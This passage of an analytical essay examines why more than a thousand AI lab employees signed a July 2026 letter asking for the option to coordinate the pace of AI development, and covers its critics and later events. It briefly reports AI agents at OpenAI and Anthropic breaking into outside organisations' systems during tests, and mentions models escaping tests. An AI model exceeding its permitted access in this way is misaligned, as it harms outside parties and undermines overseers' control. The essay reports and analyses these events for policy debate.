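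Nanda's case allows a clearer comparison because he worked at Google DeepMind both times. In September 2025 he dismissed a ban as politically unrealistic. In July 2026 he wrote that coordinating a change of pace might be necessary and would need preparation, so having "the *option* is obviously good". He could hold both opinions without having changed his mind.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers. "They don't want a pause," he told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz credits the drafters with separating preparation from action, choosing "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the worst dangers. He thinks the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

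These accounts suggest that most July signers would not have signed the 2025 statement even in July, but they do not prove it, because nobody offered the same employees both texts at the same time. A new count of lab employees on the 2025 list would help. An increase of hundreds since the previous autumn would suggest that the change in circumstances mattered more than the change in wording, and little increase would suggest the reverse.

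### Anonymity and cover from executives

Anonymity may have brought in more signatures than the 267 anonymous ones, because employees were probably more willing to sign a long list, even if some of the names were hidden. The organisers also published more than a thousand signatures at once, so nobody at a large lab had to be the first to sign publicly. Tegmark's offer of conditional signatures was meant to solve the same problem.

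Many of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that endorsed the letter. They may have worried more about future employers, governments or hostile strangers than about their current managers. One anonymous Anthropic employee commented that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". A person might not want their name on that comment even if their chief executive agreed with it.

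Anthropic's lead in signers may owe more to the kind of people it hires than to Amodei's signature. Anthropic had the highest share of signers in 2026, when Amodei signed, but it was also ahead in 2025, when none of its leaders did. Using Trask's staff totals for both years, the six Anthropic employees who signed the institute's 2025 statement were about 0.11% of the company's staff, and the four from OpenAI were about 0.04% of theirs, a ratio of nearly three to one. In July 2026 the ratio was again about three to one. The 2025 ratio is rough, because one more OpenAI signer would have changed it considerably and both companies have probably grown since then.

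Meta is an exception. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Sixty-two Meta employees still signed, whereas the institute had counted none the year before. They had the support of several senior colleagues, but not Zuckerberg's. A chief executive's support evidently helps less than one might expect, or a respected scientist's support can replace it.

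The effect of executive support is also hard to separate from the effect of the wording. Amodei could sign in July because the text let him continue to run Anthropic. If the organisers had asked for a prohibition, they would probably have lost his signature and the company's endorsement, and other employees would have had much less protection.

### Nine months of progress and a month of incidents

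In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Nolan reports that OpenAI's incident caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. Mowshowitz thought afterwards that OpenAI might need to halt some of its work. Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the letter read almost like "a call for help".

The signers' comments suggest that the incidents played a smaller part. Only one signer, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face by name, while many more wrote about how fast AI was improving. Some may have written their comments before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, so it cannot explain the launch-day total unless the company's staff already knew. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that later details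 of OpenAI's incident left many people "far more alarmed", but those details could have influenced only people who signed after the launch.

AI progress probably mattered more. In October 2025, most lab employees had not yet encountered in their own work the problem that a request for tools to control automated AI research would have addressed. By the following July, people like Cloud and Joseph were describing it from their own jobs. This explains why the request seemed urgent, but not why it was so cautious. If progress alone had moved the signers, more of the 70 commenters would probably have asked for an immediate slowdown or a ban.

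Most likely, the mild wording made a large coalition possible, and rapid progress gave its members a reason to act that summer. Recruitment aimed at the labs then led staff who agreed with the letter to sign it. Anonymity had a smaller direct effect, and nobody has measured how much executives' support added.

### Critics who found the letter too weak

Soares, who had signed the 2025 statement despite his doubts about its conditions, went through the new letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and welcomed its clarity about automated AI research, but thought the signers were "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, officials would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying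 that the bridge could greatly improve people's journeys but that this was not guaranteed.

He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". The public might take it to mean models that sometimes escape from tests, while some signers meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it as necessary for a broad coalition. Readers may underestimate how worried the signers are, whereas in 2023 they overestimated Schneier's fear because he had signed.

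Soares saw little use in the security measures and oversight that the signers wanted time for, since he does not expect either to restrain a superintelligence that can improve itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this version on its merits but supported the drafters' decision not to use it. He and Soares disagree about how much candour to give up for more signatures. If politicians respond mainly to the number and rank of the signers, the softer wording makes sense. If they need to hear that the danger is extreme before they will do anything difficult, a blunt letter with a hundred signers may achieve more than a gentle one with a thousand.

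A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter doubted that the letter would achieve much. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. But these signers, the reader said, needed to change the policy of a government unwilling to give up control of a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to officials who know they lack expertise and want cover to act.

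### September 2026

Two months later, three people who had signed the July letter went beyond it in public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. In July, Amodei had asked for the means to slow down, and he was now saying that the industry should use them. Under his plan, companies could still build superintelligence without meeting the 2025 statement's two conditions.

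In the same month, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Neither they nor Amodei are known to have called for a ban on superintelligence.

Fear of punishment is a poor explanation for Hubinger's position on a ban, because most employers would find his public estimate at least as unwelcome as a signature. He may doubt that a ban would work, or think that Anthropic's research is the better hope, but he has not publicly explained why he doesn't call for one. Coxon no longer had managers to consider, though he may still have had future employers in mind. Their cases show that a researcher can consider extinction a serious possibility, feel free to say so, and still not ask for the ban that the 2025 signers wanted.
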